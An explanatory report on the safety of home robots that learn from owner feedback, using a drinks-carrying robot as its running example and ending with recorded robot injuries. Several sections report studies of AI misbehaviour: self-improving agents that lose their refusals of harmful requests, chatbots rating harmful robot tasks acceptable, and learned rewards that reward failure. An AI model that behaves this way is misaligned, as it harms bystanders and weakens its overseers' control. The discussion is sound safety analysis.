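Some things are easier to show than to describe. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes imitation learning from demonstrations as the simplest way to obtain a policy. A person performs the task by moving the robot's arm or steering it remotely, while a program records what the robot senses, *x*, and what it does, *a*, at each moment. Training then adjusts the policy's weights, θ, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

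maximize Σ log π_θ(*a* | *x*)

where the sum covers every recorded moment. The policy therefore learns everything the recordings consistently contain, including things the person didn't mean to teach. If the owner demonstrates the trip to the sofa ten times in an empty room, the recordings contain no example of slowing down for somebody.

Large models usually need many recordings, but simpler ones can learn from a few. A *probabilistic movement primitive* stores the average of several recorded movements and how much they varied at each point. If three recordings pass the coffee table at distances of 20, 30 and 40 centimeters, the average is 30 centimeters and the standard deviation is 10. The robot can adjust its path somewhat there, for example if the cup is in a new place, but it stays close to the average wherever the recordings vary little.

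*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of how well people without technical training can teach a robot by demonstration. The researchers plan to recruit nurses, therapists, relatives, neighbors and others who care for older adults and have no background in robotics or computer science. Participants will guide a pair of JACO 2 arms by hand in the Aware Home, a research house at Georgia Tech.

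One group will make three visits. On the first, they will practice dividing tasks into skills and watch videos of an expert doing the same. On the second, they will teach the robot new tasks with three kinds of help: feedback from a language model on their plan, a replay of what the robot has learned, and a preview of its movement in augmented reality. On the third, they will choose their own tasks. The other group will skip the first visit so that the researchers can measure what the training adds. The researchers will also compare how well people expect the robot to perform with how well it does. This matters for safety because an owner who overestimates what a robot has learned may supervise it too little.

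The August 2026 paper is a protocol and reports no results. It remains unclear how well care providers can teach a robot without an expert in the room.

### Taking over when the robot errs

A robot trained only to copy demonstrations tends to perform worse as a task goes on. A small error puts it in a situation slightly different from any in the recordings, which makes its next action less reliable, and the errors build up. People can counter this by letting the robot try the task and taking over when it goes wrong. Recording these corrections gives the robot examples of how to recover from mistakes it actually makes.

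The American company Physical Intelligence combined such interventions with trial and error in a method called Recap. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how it works:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert operator takes over during some of them.
2. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict how many time steps remain until success. Each step costs one point, and failure costs a large number of points.
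3. The program compares what happened after each action with that prediction. The difference is the action's *advantage*.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works on its own, it always receives the positive label.

Writing *V* for the predicted score, the advantage is

advantage = points over the next few steps + *V*(later) − *V*(now)

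Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the advantage exceeds the task's threshold, the action gets the positive label.

With Recap, the robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed roughly half as often when making espresso and folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In a separate test, two rounds of 600 attempts each trained a robot not to fold T-shirts with the collar face down, and it then succeeded 97% of the time. However, few owners would watch a robot make 1,200 attempts at folding a T-shirt, and the people who intervened in these experiments were experts.

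Recap would also need changes before it could learn safely from owners. It labels every human correction as positive, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always correct well. If an owner took control to rush the robot past a guest, that correction would also be labeled positive. The scoring also favors speed. The drinks robot would lose points for waiting three seconds for a child to pass, but it would lose none for a near miss unless the person labeling the attempt counted it as a failure.

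Physical Intelligence's next model needs less training for each task. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on recordings from Recap robots, demonstrations, interventions, failures and data from homes. The data included labels for how long each attempt took, how good it was and where the robot made mistakes. The model matched the specialized Recap models on their own tasks and completed more tasks per hour than they did in box building and varied laundry.

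It can also follow spoken coaching step by step. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. Engineers can then use the coaching to train a second policy that issues the same instructions, so the robot no longer needs the coach. An owner might naturally teach in a similar way, but the robot needs this extra training to retain what it was taught.

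### Learning from many robots and homes

One household produces little data, so companies combine recordings from many places. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed robots to a single policy. The robots restocked groceries, brewed tea and mixed drinks, and a person sometimes intervened. The robots sent their recordings to a central program, which updated the policy and periodically sent it back to all of them. The policy averaged a 95% success rate across eight tasks, typically after a few hours of real-world practice.

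Figure collects data from people as well as robots. It pays people to film themselves doing chores, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model without this data. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The comparison suggests that varied data from people helps a robot cope with a new home.

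Neither result shows what happens when thousands of owners contribute feedback. Pooling that feedback would raise privacy questions. Also, if most owners rewarded quick deliveries, a robot could speed up in the home of someone who had never asked for it.

### Where the change is stored

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that store what they learn in their policies, memories, skills or program code. Where a robot stores a change largely determines whether its owner can inspect and undo it.

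| Storage place | How easy it is to read | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting or decision tree | Easy, since the value or rule is explicit | Restore the old value or rule |
| Text memory | Easy, but its effect depends on the model that interprets it | Edit or delete the entry |
| Small add-on module | Usually hard, since it consists of numbers | Remove it, along with anything else it has learned |
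| Policy weights | Very hard | Restore an earlier copy, or retrain without the unwanted data |
| Model shared by all the manufacturer's robots | Very hard, and the owner may have no access | The manufacturer has to change it, normally for every robot |

The same text memory can produce different behavior when the model that reads it changes. "The owner likes tea quickly" could lead to one speed under this month's model and another under next month's. This could easily happen when the model runs on the manufacturer's computers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), for example, offers hosted models that customers can train on their own data, and promises rapid updates to the underlying models. Deleting the sentence may not remove its effect if the robot has already used it to train something else.

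Add-on modules can correct a robot's behavior without changing its main policy. *BEE* (2026) describes a small *residual policy*, trained on human corrections, that adjusts the actions of a vision-language-action model. *Zetta ζ* (2026) instead stores its fixes as separate mechanisms that detect and repair recurring problems, such as an unstable grip. Engineers should find these mechanisms easier to inspect than a network's weights, since they refer to physical quantities such as the gripper's alignment.

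The manufacturer may later train the main policy to imitate the robot with its add-on, a process called *distillation*. After that, deleting the add-on no longer removes the learned behavior, because the main policy has learned it too. Engineers use distillation to add a specialized model's skills to a general one, and π0.7 learned the behavior of the Recap robots in much the same way.

Changes to policy weights can sometimes be undone. Amin and colleagues start each round of Recap from the original pretrained model, rather than from the previous round's result, to reduce drift. A manufacturer that did the same and kept its recordings could delete an owner's bad corrections and train again. The owner could not do this alone. Restoring an old copy of the weights would be quicker, but it would also erase everything useful the robot had learned since then.

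A robot's speed can be set outside the model's weights, where people can see it. π0.7 takes the desired duration of a task as a number in its text instructions, next to the desired quality. Ai and colleagues normally ask for a duration near the fast end of the recordings, but someone could read that number and change it without retraining the model. If the drinks robot worked this way, the owner's repeated requests for speed could change one visible number, which a worried partner could change back.

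## How a harmless preference becomes a hazard

Owner feedback is more dangerous when it changes something less visible than a speed setting or leaves out something the robot needed to learn. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a preference also affects how much force a physical robot applies, so a mistaken preference can compromise safety as well as service.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations and software agents. Physical robots have made some of the underlying learning errors in laboratories. The robot Nexi credited praise to the wrong action, and people who pushed a robot arm taught it things they didn't intend. But none of the studies below reports an injury, so the claim that these errors can lead to one is still an inference.

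### A feature that no choice tested

The drinks robot learned a weight of about 2.2 on speed from routes that all had the same clearance. Suppose it now has to choose between a direct route and a detour. The direct route scores one unit higher on speed but passes 0.2 meters from the spot where a child plays on the floor. The detour stays 1.2 meters away. If *w* is the weight on each meter of clearance, then

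*R*(direct) − *R*(detour) = 2.2 × 1 + *w* × (0.2 − 1.2) = 2.2 − *w*

The robot takes the direct route unless *w* is greater than 2.2. The owner's answers would have been equally likely if *w* were 0, 1 or 10, so the robot uses whatever value it started with. If that value is zero, the direct route scores 2.2 higher than the alternative.

A sensible factory default may not be enough to protect the child. Suppose the robot arrived with a weight of 1 on clearance and 0.5 on speed, so it preferred the detour by 0.5. If the owner's answers then raise the weight on speed to 2.2, the robot will prefer the direct route by 1.2, even though its weight on clearance is still 1 and the owner never saw a choice that involved the child's clearance.

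Demonstrations can leave the same gap. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, because it is hard to control everything at once. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates a particular path is

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β × *w* × *F*)

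where the sum covers all the features, *F* is a feature's total along the path, *w* is the weight the person wants it to have and β is how much attention the person paid to it. If β is zero, every value of *w* fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on the cup. Standard methods assume the former and give the feature a low weight.

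Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people teaching a real Franka arm. The robot learned the intended reward significantly better when it named the neglected feature and asked for new demonstrations than when it only collected more of them. In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the neglected feature is the distance between a person and a robot carrying a mug of coffee. A standard program started from the faulty demonstrations and had to use its first questions to correct what it had learned from them. In simulation, a program that took into account which features the teacher had neglected did up to 30.8% better when it could ask only a few questions. These experiments are good evidence that people can fail to teach a robot to keep its distance even when they care about that distance. They measured how well the robot learned people's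 preferences, but did not measure how often it hit anyone.

### Hazards too rare for feedback

Even an attentive owner can only react to what happens. Suppose a child crosses the robot's path on 1 trip in 1,000, and each trip is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no crossing in 200 trips is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

At five drinks a day, 200 trips take 40 days. By then, about 82% of owners will have seen no crossing, and many of them will reasonably think the faster robot is safe. An owner would need about 3,000 trips, or 20 months, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

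If 10,000 such robots make 200 trips each, they will meet about 2,000 crossings in two million trips. The manufacturer could learn a lot from these crossings, but only if the robots record them and send the records back. Otherwise, the crossings remain scattered across about 1,800 homes, most of which have had just one.

Real crossings would also be concentrated in certain homes. If all 2,000 happened in the fifth of homes that have a small child, about 87% of owners would never see one. Those owners would have no reason to ask for a slower robot, and if the manufacturer pooled all owners' ratings, they would outvote the families with children.

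The rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare hazard, such as a dog asleep in a dark hallway or a guest who suddenly stands up. Two hundred uneventful trips rule out, with 95% confidence, only hazards that occur on more than about 1.5% of trips. Merker and colleagues note that teachers cannot show a robot how to handle features that stay constant or rarely come up during training.

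### The right preference in the wrong setting

A robot can learn a preference that fits every example and still apply it wrongly elsewhere. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with a simulated arm that feeds a person with a spoon. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward function and trained a second reward function on them. The learned function predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the original. The learned function rewarded moving the spoon toward the person's head and even behind it.

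The error arose because the program learned to reduce the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, rather than the distance between them. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached from the front, where the two are equal. The difference is +10 when the spoon is 10 centimeters in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −15 when the spoon is 15 centimeters behind it, so the position behind the mouth scores best.

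The learned reward gave the faulty robot an average score of 277 and the competent one 124. The faulty robot would not detect the fault from its own score, and further training could make its behavior worse. In a second task, scratching an itch on a person's arm, success fell from 97% to about 1%. These results show that a learned reward can pass a test on familiar situations and fail badly in new ones. Tien and colleagues used simulated robots and computer-generated preferences, so the percentages are not estimates of success rates in homes.

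*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a simpler case from a video game. During training, the coin that the player had to collect was always on the right, so programs could learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Similarly, the drinks robot might learn that fast trips are good because its owner approved of them on quiet afternoons with a clear floor, even though they are no longer good on a Saturday with six guests.

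A preference can become hazardous when the owner changes, even if the room doesn't. An owner who liked a fast-moving robot in March may be on crutches in June. Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps old data indefinitely may continue adapting to the person as they used to be. If the manufacturer reuses the model for someone else, that person gets a robot adapted to another user. Nguyen and colleagues note that a humanoid can monitor changes in its surroundings and its own body but has no clear signal that its user's preferences have changed.

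### Near misses that cost nothing

Rewarding a robot for speed encourages it to keep taking shortcuts, because a near miss, which the owner may not even see, usually doesn't lower its score.

To see how far this could go, suppose the robot passes a seated person on every trip. The person's foot moves toward or away from its path by an amount that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 centimeters. If the robot leaves 60 centimeters, it touches the foot about once in 32,000 passes. Now suppose that it moves one centimeter closer after every ten trips without a complaint:

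| Trips completed | Clearance | Chance of contact on the next pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 cm | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 150 | 45 cm | about 1 in 740 |
| 300 | 30 cm | about 1 in 44 |

After 150 trips, the robot's margin has shrunk so much that each pass is more than 40 times as likely to end in contact as the first. But about 95% of owners have seen no contact, so the robot's record still looks excellent.

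No experiment described here has measured a home robot's clearance shrinking in this way, but some evidence suggests that feedback can miss the moments when people feel unsafe. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback that people volunteered while working with a robot with feedback that the system requested. People volunteered less feedback, but it contained more information about how safe they felt and appeared more sensitive to safety violations. The requested feedback captured neither, even though people had formed a poor impression of the robot's safety. A drinks robot that asks for a star rating after serving the cup could miss the moment when its owner flinched.

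### Praise for the wrong action

Even when a robot links praise to the right trip, it can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a robot bringing tea fills the cup higher than usual, skips its pause at the doorway and takes the direct route. The owner says "perfect" because the tea is hotter than usual. The fuller cup may have kept it hot, but the robot could just as easily conclude that it should stop pausing at doorways. Corrections are ambiguous too. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) note in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a single correction to a robot's movement changes many features at once.

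The clearest example of misplaced credit involves customer service software. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that software agents that improve from their own experience can become less safe without anyone attacking them or intending it, a process it calls "misevolution". Nguyen and colleagues use the study as a warning for humanoids. In one experiment, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations and saved what happened in memory. The researchers tested it with ten requests every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

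One satisfied customer, who had done nothing wrong, was enough to cause the mistake. A home robot that stores successful episodes and looks them up later could make the same mistake, though nobody has repeated the experiment on a physical robot.

### Excessive compliance with the owner

Robots that learn from approval can also learn not to object. For example, the drinks robot might stop because the child is near its path, and the owner, who can see that the child is about to move, might tell it to keep going. The instruction is reasonable on that occasion. But if the owner gives it every evening, or gives each pause a thumbs-down, the robot may learn that stopping for the child is a mistake.

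Language models add a further problem because they may approve a harmful request. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, told four chatbots available in December 2023 that they each controlled a robot with arms and asked them to rate how acceptable 31 harmful tasks were. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, rated ten of the tasks acceptable. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 rated eight acceptable, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one.

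Most of these tasks concern deliberate abuse, such as blackmail or theft. The one task that all four chatbots accepted was moving a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, out of reach without permission, which could easily happen by accident. An owner who likes a tidy hallway might ask the robot to put the walking frame in the corner, and a visiting grandparent could then try to cross the room without it. Hundt and colleagues also found that wording mattered. All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, which suggests that a model that responds to alarming words may miss a hazard described without them.

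*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (King's College London, 2025) describes how robots responded to harmful instructions, but the researchers tested text from chatbots without moving any robots. The chatbots are three years old, so the counts are a poor guide to how often current models would fail. Each chatbot also rated each task only once under each set of instructions. The study is still good evidence that a capable language model can accept an instruction without considering who depends on the object being moved.

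### Losing a safety skill during an update

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different skills. When training on new data changes those weights, the robot can get worse at skills the new data doesn't include. Engineers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Rarely used skills, such as stopping when a child runs in front of the robot, are less likely to appear in the new data than skills the robot uses every day.

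An average score can hide the loss. Suppose the drinks robot succeeds on 95% of ordinary trips and stops correctly for 99% of crossings, which happen on 1 trip in 1,000. An update raises its success on ordinary trips to 97% but cuts correct stops at crossings to about 50%. Its overall score still rises from 95.0% to just under 97.0%. Both the owner and an engineer who checked only the average would notice an improvement.

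Forgetting is a familiar problem in robot learning. Nguyen and colleagues report that SkillsCrafter, a system that learned 18 manipulation skills, had a forgetting rate of 16%, compared with 20.8% for its strongest competitor. Another system, LEGION, learned ten tasks with no measured forgetting, so the problem isn't inevitable. Researchers usually measure forgetting on ordinary tasks, but a robot could remember all of those and still forget how to react to a child. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly prevents an update from weakening a protected set of safety skills.

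After a round of self-training, a computer-using agent studied by Shao and colleagues no longer avoided phishing websites or refused harmful instructions. Other models became less safe even when their self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one of them, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. If robots behave similarly, a manufacturer could not rely on removing dangerous examples from the training data, because the harm may come from what the data leaves out.

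A robot should forget some things, such as the calibration of a gripper it no longer has. Nguyen and colleagues treat wear and other changes in the robot's body as another cause of unsafe learning that the software study could not cover. If a robot's model of its own arm is out of date, a speed it tested in simulation may no longer be safe in the kitchen.

### Safety that erodes as memories build up

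An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model. The agent worked through a standard set of software problems three times and, after each round, summarized strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these summaries in memory, and 54.4% afterward. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

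These memories came from solving ordinary programming problems. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on what worked before and reason too little about the present request. To test this more directly, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In one medical case, calming the patient and suggesting deep breaths had worked well before, so the agent gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Across seven leading language models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8% with the histories and zero without them.

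Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average to 51.4%, so wording was only part of the problem. The researchers chose these cases to contain tempting bad habits, so an ordinary history would probably do less damage. The comparison with no memory is still striking because the models and final requests were the same.

A home robot's memory might contain "the owner was pleased when the tea came quickly" 50 times and "a child was on the floor" once. If a language model reads this history before planning the next trip, the frequent entry could outweigh the rare one. The mechanism could carry over fairly directly to robots that use language models and text memories, but all of Shao and colleagues' results come from software agents, whose mistakes involved code, refunds and bad advice.

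### Dependence and biased user models

Personalization can also do harm by changing the people who use the robot. Andriella and colleagues describe how a robot can erode its user's autonomy by helping too much. If it always acts before the person does, the person may stop making decisions, lose confidence and eventually lose skills. Someone who no longer follows what the robot is doing is also less able to step in when it goes wrong. The researchers cite a resident of an elder-care home who refused to sleep without a Paro robot, and they warn that taking a robot away could suddenly leave a dependent person without the abilities they used to have.

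The usual measures of success can hide this hazard. If the drinks robot starts bringing tea before anyone asks, its owner makes fewer requests and waits less, so a program that measures convenience would record an improvement. But if the owner is recovering from an operation, the walk to the kitchen may have been useful exercise. Evidence from factories supports part of this concern. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025) describes an experiment in which more robot assistance with polishing helped workers recover from fatigue but made them less aware of what was happening.

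User models can be biased from the start if the robot uses a person's age, disability or culture to fill gaps in its data. Hundt and colleagues asked an older version of GPT-3.5 how close a robot should come to different people. It predicted that only autistic people would prefer a robot that stayed far away. A robot that used such predictions would choose its distance from people by stereotype, before they had told it what they wanted. Hundt and colleagues also cite audits in which the software that robots use to detect people was more likely to miss children.

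A biased model can then produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose the drinks robot infers that its owner's elderly mother doesn't mind close passes. She pulls in her feet whenever it approaches and says nothing, so it records another trip without a complaint, and its confidence in the inference grows. Andriella and colleagues point out that such a robot succeeds by its own measure, because it predicts the person's behavior accurately. They therefore recommend outside evaluation of whether the model represents the person fairly. Their argument draws on research about recommendation systems and human-robot interaction, and the link to physical injury is mostly an inference.

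### How personalization can make a robot safer

A robot that never adapts can be unsafe. A factory speed setting that suits a healthy adult may be too fast for someone with poor balance, who remains at risk if they cannot change it. Feedback can correct this. For example, after the paralyzed user said the robot was too fast, that remark became a rule to approach slowly.

Physical evidence for this view comes mostly from factories. Fant-Male and Pieters reviewed 80 studies of personalized collaboration with industrial robots. In one, researchers matched a robot's speed to its human partner's pace during assembly. The partner's stress, tracked with heart measurements, fell while production stayed high. In another, the robot adjusted its speed and its distance from the person and from their head to suit how much the person trusted it. Experienced users were happy to tune these settings themselves,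 while novices preferred the robot to choose. A worker who feels rushed by a machine is probably more likely to make a dangerous mistake, though lower stress doesn't necessarily mean fewer injuries.

Personalization can also limit force. Nguyen and colleagues describe GentleHumanoid, a control system that lets people set a maximum force between 5 and 15 newtons. The lowest setting is gentle enough to hold a balloon, and the highest can help a person stand up. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the arm gave way at about 10 newtons, while two stiffer controllers required 24.6 and 51.1 newtons. A single fixed limit would be either too weak to help someone up or stronger than necessary for a hug.

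A robot could learn about safety from people who never mention it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proposes that robots and other learning systems could learn safe behavior from many people's preferences and reuse it in new tasks. If most people dislike it when a robot rushes past their legs, their choices will reflect this without anyone writing a rule. The method assumes that the crowd broadly agrees about what is safe, which its developers acknowledge may not be true.

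These benefits make a ban on personalization hard to justify on safety grounds. The case for personalization is strongest when the person who adjusts the robot is also the person it might hurt. A factory worker whose pace the robot matches, for example, feels the effect immediately and can object. But when an owner asks a home robot to move faster, a child on the floor takes much of the risk.

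## People who never gave the robot any feedback

The drinks robot learned how to cross the room entirely from the feedback of someone sitting on the sofa. The child on the floor has never given it any feedback, whether by rating it, choosing between two routes or pushing its arm.

### What an owner's feedback leaves out

Owners usually care about the people around them, and a parent who sees the robot brush past a child will probably correct it. But the child's interests enter the learned reward only to the extent that the owner notices them and acts on them. Suppose the direct route is worth 2.2 to the owner because it is faster, and costs the child 3 in fright and risk of a scald. If *k* is the share of that cost that affects the owner's choices, the robot learns to value the direct route over the detour by

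2.2 − 3*k*

The robot takes the detour only if *k* is above 0.73. A parent who is watching closely might have a *k* near 1, but the same parent looking at a phone has a *k* near 0. An owner whose downstairs neighbor can hear the robot walking at midnight also has a *k* near 0. Economists call harms like these externalities, because they fall on someone other than the person making the choice.

More training on the same feedback can make the problem worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang (2021) modeled an agent whose reward covers only some of the things people value, in a world with limited resources. The agent gains by moving resources away from whatever the reward omits, and Zhuang found conditions under which optimizing the reward indefinitely drives overall value arbitrarily low. In a living room, the limited resource might be floor space, since the robot can shorten its path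 by taking space from the child's play area. Furniture and slow motors limit how far this can go, so the theorem is better evidence about the direction of the change than about its size.

Zhuang also found that outcomes can improve if the reward can include everything that matters, or if people can revise it over time. The drinks robot's owner can revise its reward every evening, but a visiting child can't.

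### Adding other people's interests to the reward

One repair is to give bystanders their own terms in the reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did this for simulated agents. Applied to a home robot, one version of their method looks like this:

*R*(robot) = α₁ × *R*(owner) + α₂ × *R*(person 2) + α₃ × *R*(person 3) + …

The researchers call the multipliers "caring coefficients". The robot ignores anyone whose coefficient is zero, so it considers only the owner if every coefficient except α₁ is zero. An agent with positive coefficients for others has a reason to put a shared tool back after using it, because somebody else may need it. In simple grid worlds, changing the coefficients moved the agents' behavior from selfish to selfless.

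With both coefficients set to 1, the drinks robot scores the direct route at 2.2 − 3 = −0.8 relative to the detour, so it goes around the child. If a month of requests for speed raises the direct route's value to the owner from 2.2 to 4, the score becomes 4 − 3 = 1 and the robot takes the direct route, even though the danger to the child hasn't changed. Doubling the child's coefficient would restore the detour, but only until the direct route's value to the owner rose above 6.

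Several people's combined gains can also outweigh one person's loss. If the owner's partner gains 1.5 from faster tea, the original sum becomes 2.2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.7, and the robot again passes close to the child. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer another version that counts only the worst-off person instead of adding everyone up. Using the child's loss alone gives 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, so the robot takes the detour again. This version gives great influence to whoever objects most, such as a guest who dislikes robots, though a strong enough preference from the owner can still outweigh that objection.

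All these versions need numbers for what other people value. The simulated agents started with a set of possibilities and their probabilities, but a home robot may know nothing about a guest who has just arrived. Average opinions are a poor substitute because people can disagree about the same action in the same scene. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which 444 people judged robot actions in simulated living rooms, including carrying drinks. One person may welcome a robot serving food, while another may find it unsafe near children or an animal. StARS predicts each person's judgments instead of the average, which improved its predictions. However, each rater had given about 21 ratings, and a new guest has given none.

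### Making their safety a constraint

The other repair is to make bystanders' safety a condition that every route has to meet:

maximize *R*(owner), subject to a clearance of at least 1 meter from any person

The direct route passes 0.2 meters from the child, so the robot is not allowed to take it, whether the owner's weight on speed is 2.2, 4 or 400.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for treating all non-negotiable requirements in deep learning this way. One of their reasons is mathematical. Suppose a robot can choose any speed *x* from 0 to π/2, the owner's annoyance at waiting is cos *x*, and the risk to bystanders is sin *x*. If the risk may not exceed 0.5, the best speed is π/6, a third of the maximum. A designer who uses a weight *c* instead asks the robot to minimize

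cos *x* + *c* × sin *x*

The robot moves at full speed if *c* is below 1 and stands still if *c* is above 1. No weight produces the moderate speed, because the curve of the weighted sum is always lowest at one of its ends. Real tradeoffs may have a shape that lets some weight produce a compromise, but engineers usually don't know the shape in advance.

Their other reasons are practical. A weight has no obvious meaning, and in one test with a neural network, finding a suitable one took seven full training runs. Lowering a weight can also look like routine tuning, whereas anyone who reads the specification can see a change from "1 meter" to "0.5 meters". That visibility may be the greater advantage for bystanders, who can check whether a robot keeps its distance but can't judge whether a coefficient of 1.3 is enough.

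To train with a constraint, engineers often use a weight that adjusts itself. If *g* is the measured risk, *L* the limit and η the size of each adjustment, then

λ(new) = max(0, λ(old) + η × (*g* − *L*))

The penalty λ grows while the robot exceeds the limit and shrinks once the robot is below it. If an owner's preference for speed grew stronger during training, the penalty would grow too.

This doesn't guarantee compliance because, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a policy can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) cites tests on a four-legged robot in which one constrained training method produced about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes and a more cautious one about 300. These violations weren't necessarily dangerous, but the rates would be unacceptable if each violation meant carrying hot tea close to someone.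 A limit that protects a child therefore also has to be enforced while the robot is moving, whatever the policy has learned.

A constraint can also be impossible to meet. In a hallway 90 centimeters wide, the robot can't pass anyone at a distance of 1 meter, so it has to wait or turn back. A stopped robot can be an obstacle too. The robot also has to detect the child before it can keep its distance. Someone must choose the limit, and for physical contact with children that choice depends on safety standards.

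Despite these problems, a constraint is the better fix for risks of injury, because an owner can't weaken it by asking repeatedly. Weights suit noise, waiting and clutter, where it is reasonable to weigh one person's convenience against another's. Ramirez and colleagues make a similar distinction, accepting penalties for soft preferences.

### Who may instruct the robot

Many household conflicts over a robot don't involve injury. For example, one flatmate may want it to vacuum at seven in the morning while the other works nights. Andriella and colleagues warn that human feedback can be contradictory and can change over time, even when it comes from one person. A robot that always obeys the latest instruction will end up following whoever is most persistent.

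A sensible starting rule would let anyone in the room stop the robot or slow it down, but let only a few named people make it faster, stronger or more willing to come close. A mistaken "stop" usually causes a few minutes' delay, while a mistaken "faster" can spill hot tea and scald someone. One exception is a robot helping someone out of a chair. It shouldn't let go because a child shouts "stop", so it would need a safe way to finish or hold the movement.

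The rule also needs to distinguish temporary commands from lasting updates. A four-year-old should be able to stop the robot but not teach it, even by accident. A guest's request could expire when the guest leaves. Flatmates have a more equal claim, and the one who paid for the robot has no obvious right to decide how close it passes to the other.

In care settings, ownership is an even poorer guide to whose wishes should count. A daughter might buy a robot for her father and set it to remind him about lunch every ten minutes, but he is the one who has to live with it. If he can make his own decisions, his wishes about his own body and routine should normally come first. If he has dementia, he may be able to make only some decisions, and his ability may vary during the day. A care worker may need to change how the robot lifts or fetches during a shift, and may also be the person it is most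 likely to bump into.

To apply different permissions to different people, the robot has to identify who is speaking. Face and voice recognition would make that easier, but would also mean collecting more data about people who never agreed to it.

### Recorded injuries and collisions

Robots have already hurt bystanders, but none of the reports on the following cases suggest that an owner's feedback played a part. On June 1, 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a young boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, northwest China. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and was performing near children without clear barriers, and the exact cause remains unknown. NDTV reports that the boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed but complained that staff reacted slowly.

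*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes such shows as displays of programmed moves and mentions another G1 that injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance. The parents of the boy who was kicked said instead that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. In either case, a barrier would probably have kept him out of reach.

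A case from December 2025 comes closer to teaching. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a G1 that kicked an engineer while copying human movements during a test in China. Robots also copy people when they are taught by demonstration, but this one was copying in real time, and nothing in the account suggests that it had learned to kick.

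Delivery robots share the pavement with people who had no say in the matter. On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve Robotics machine repeatedly moved into his path. It then braked, and he ran into it while accelerating to get around it. *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (Disability Scoop, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that a system for predicting where pedestrians want to go, so that the robot can yield, had instead made it block his way. The robot stopped because it sensed a person close by. Serve considers a full stop its "fail-safe state", but stopping wasn't safe for someone on a moving scooter. Chaney said the scooter had been malfunctioning since the collision.

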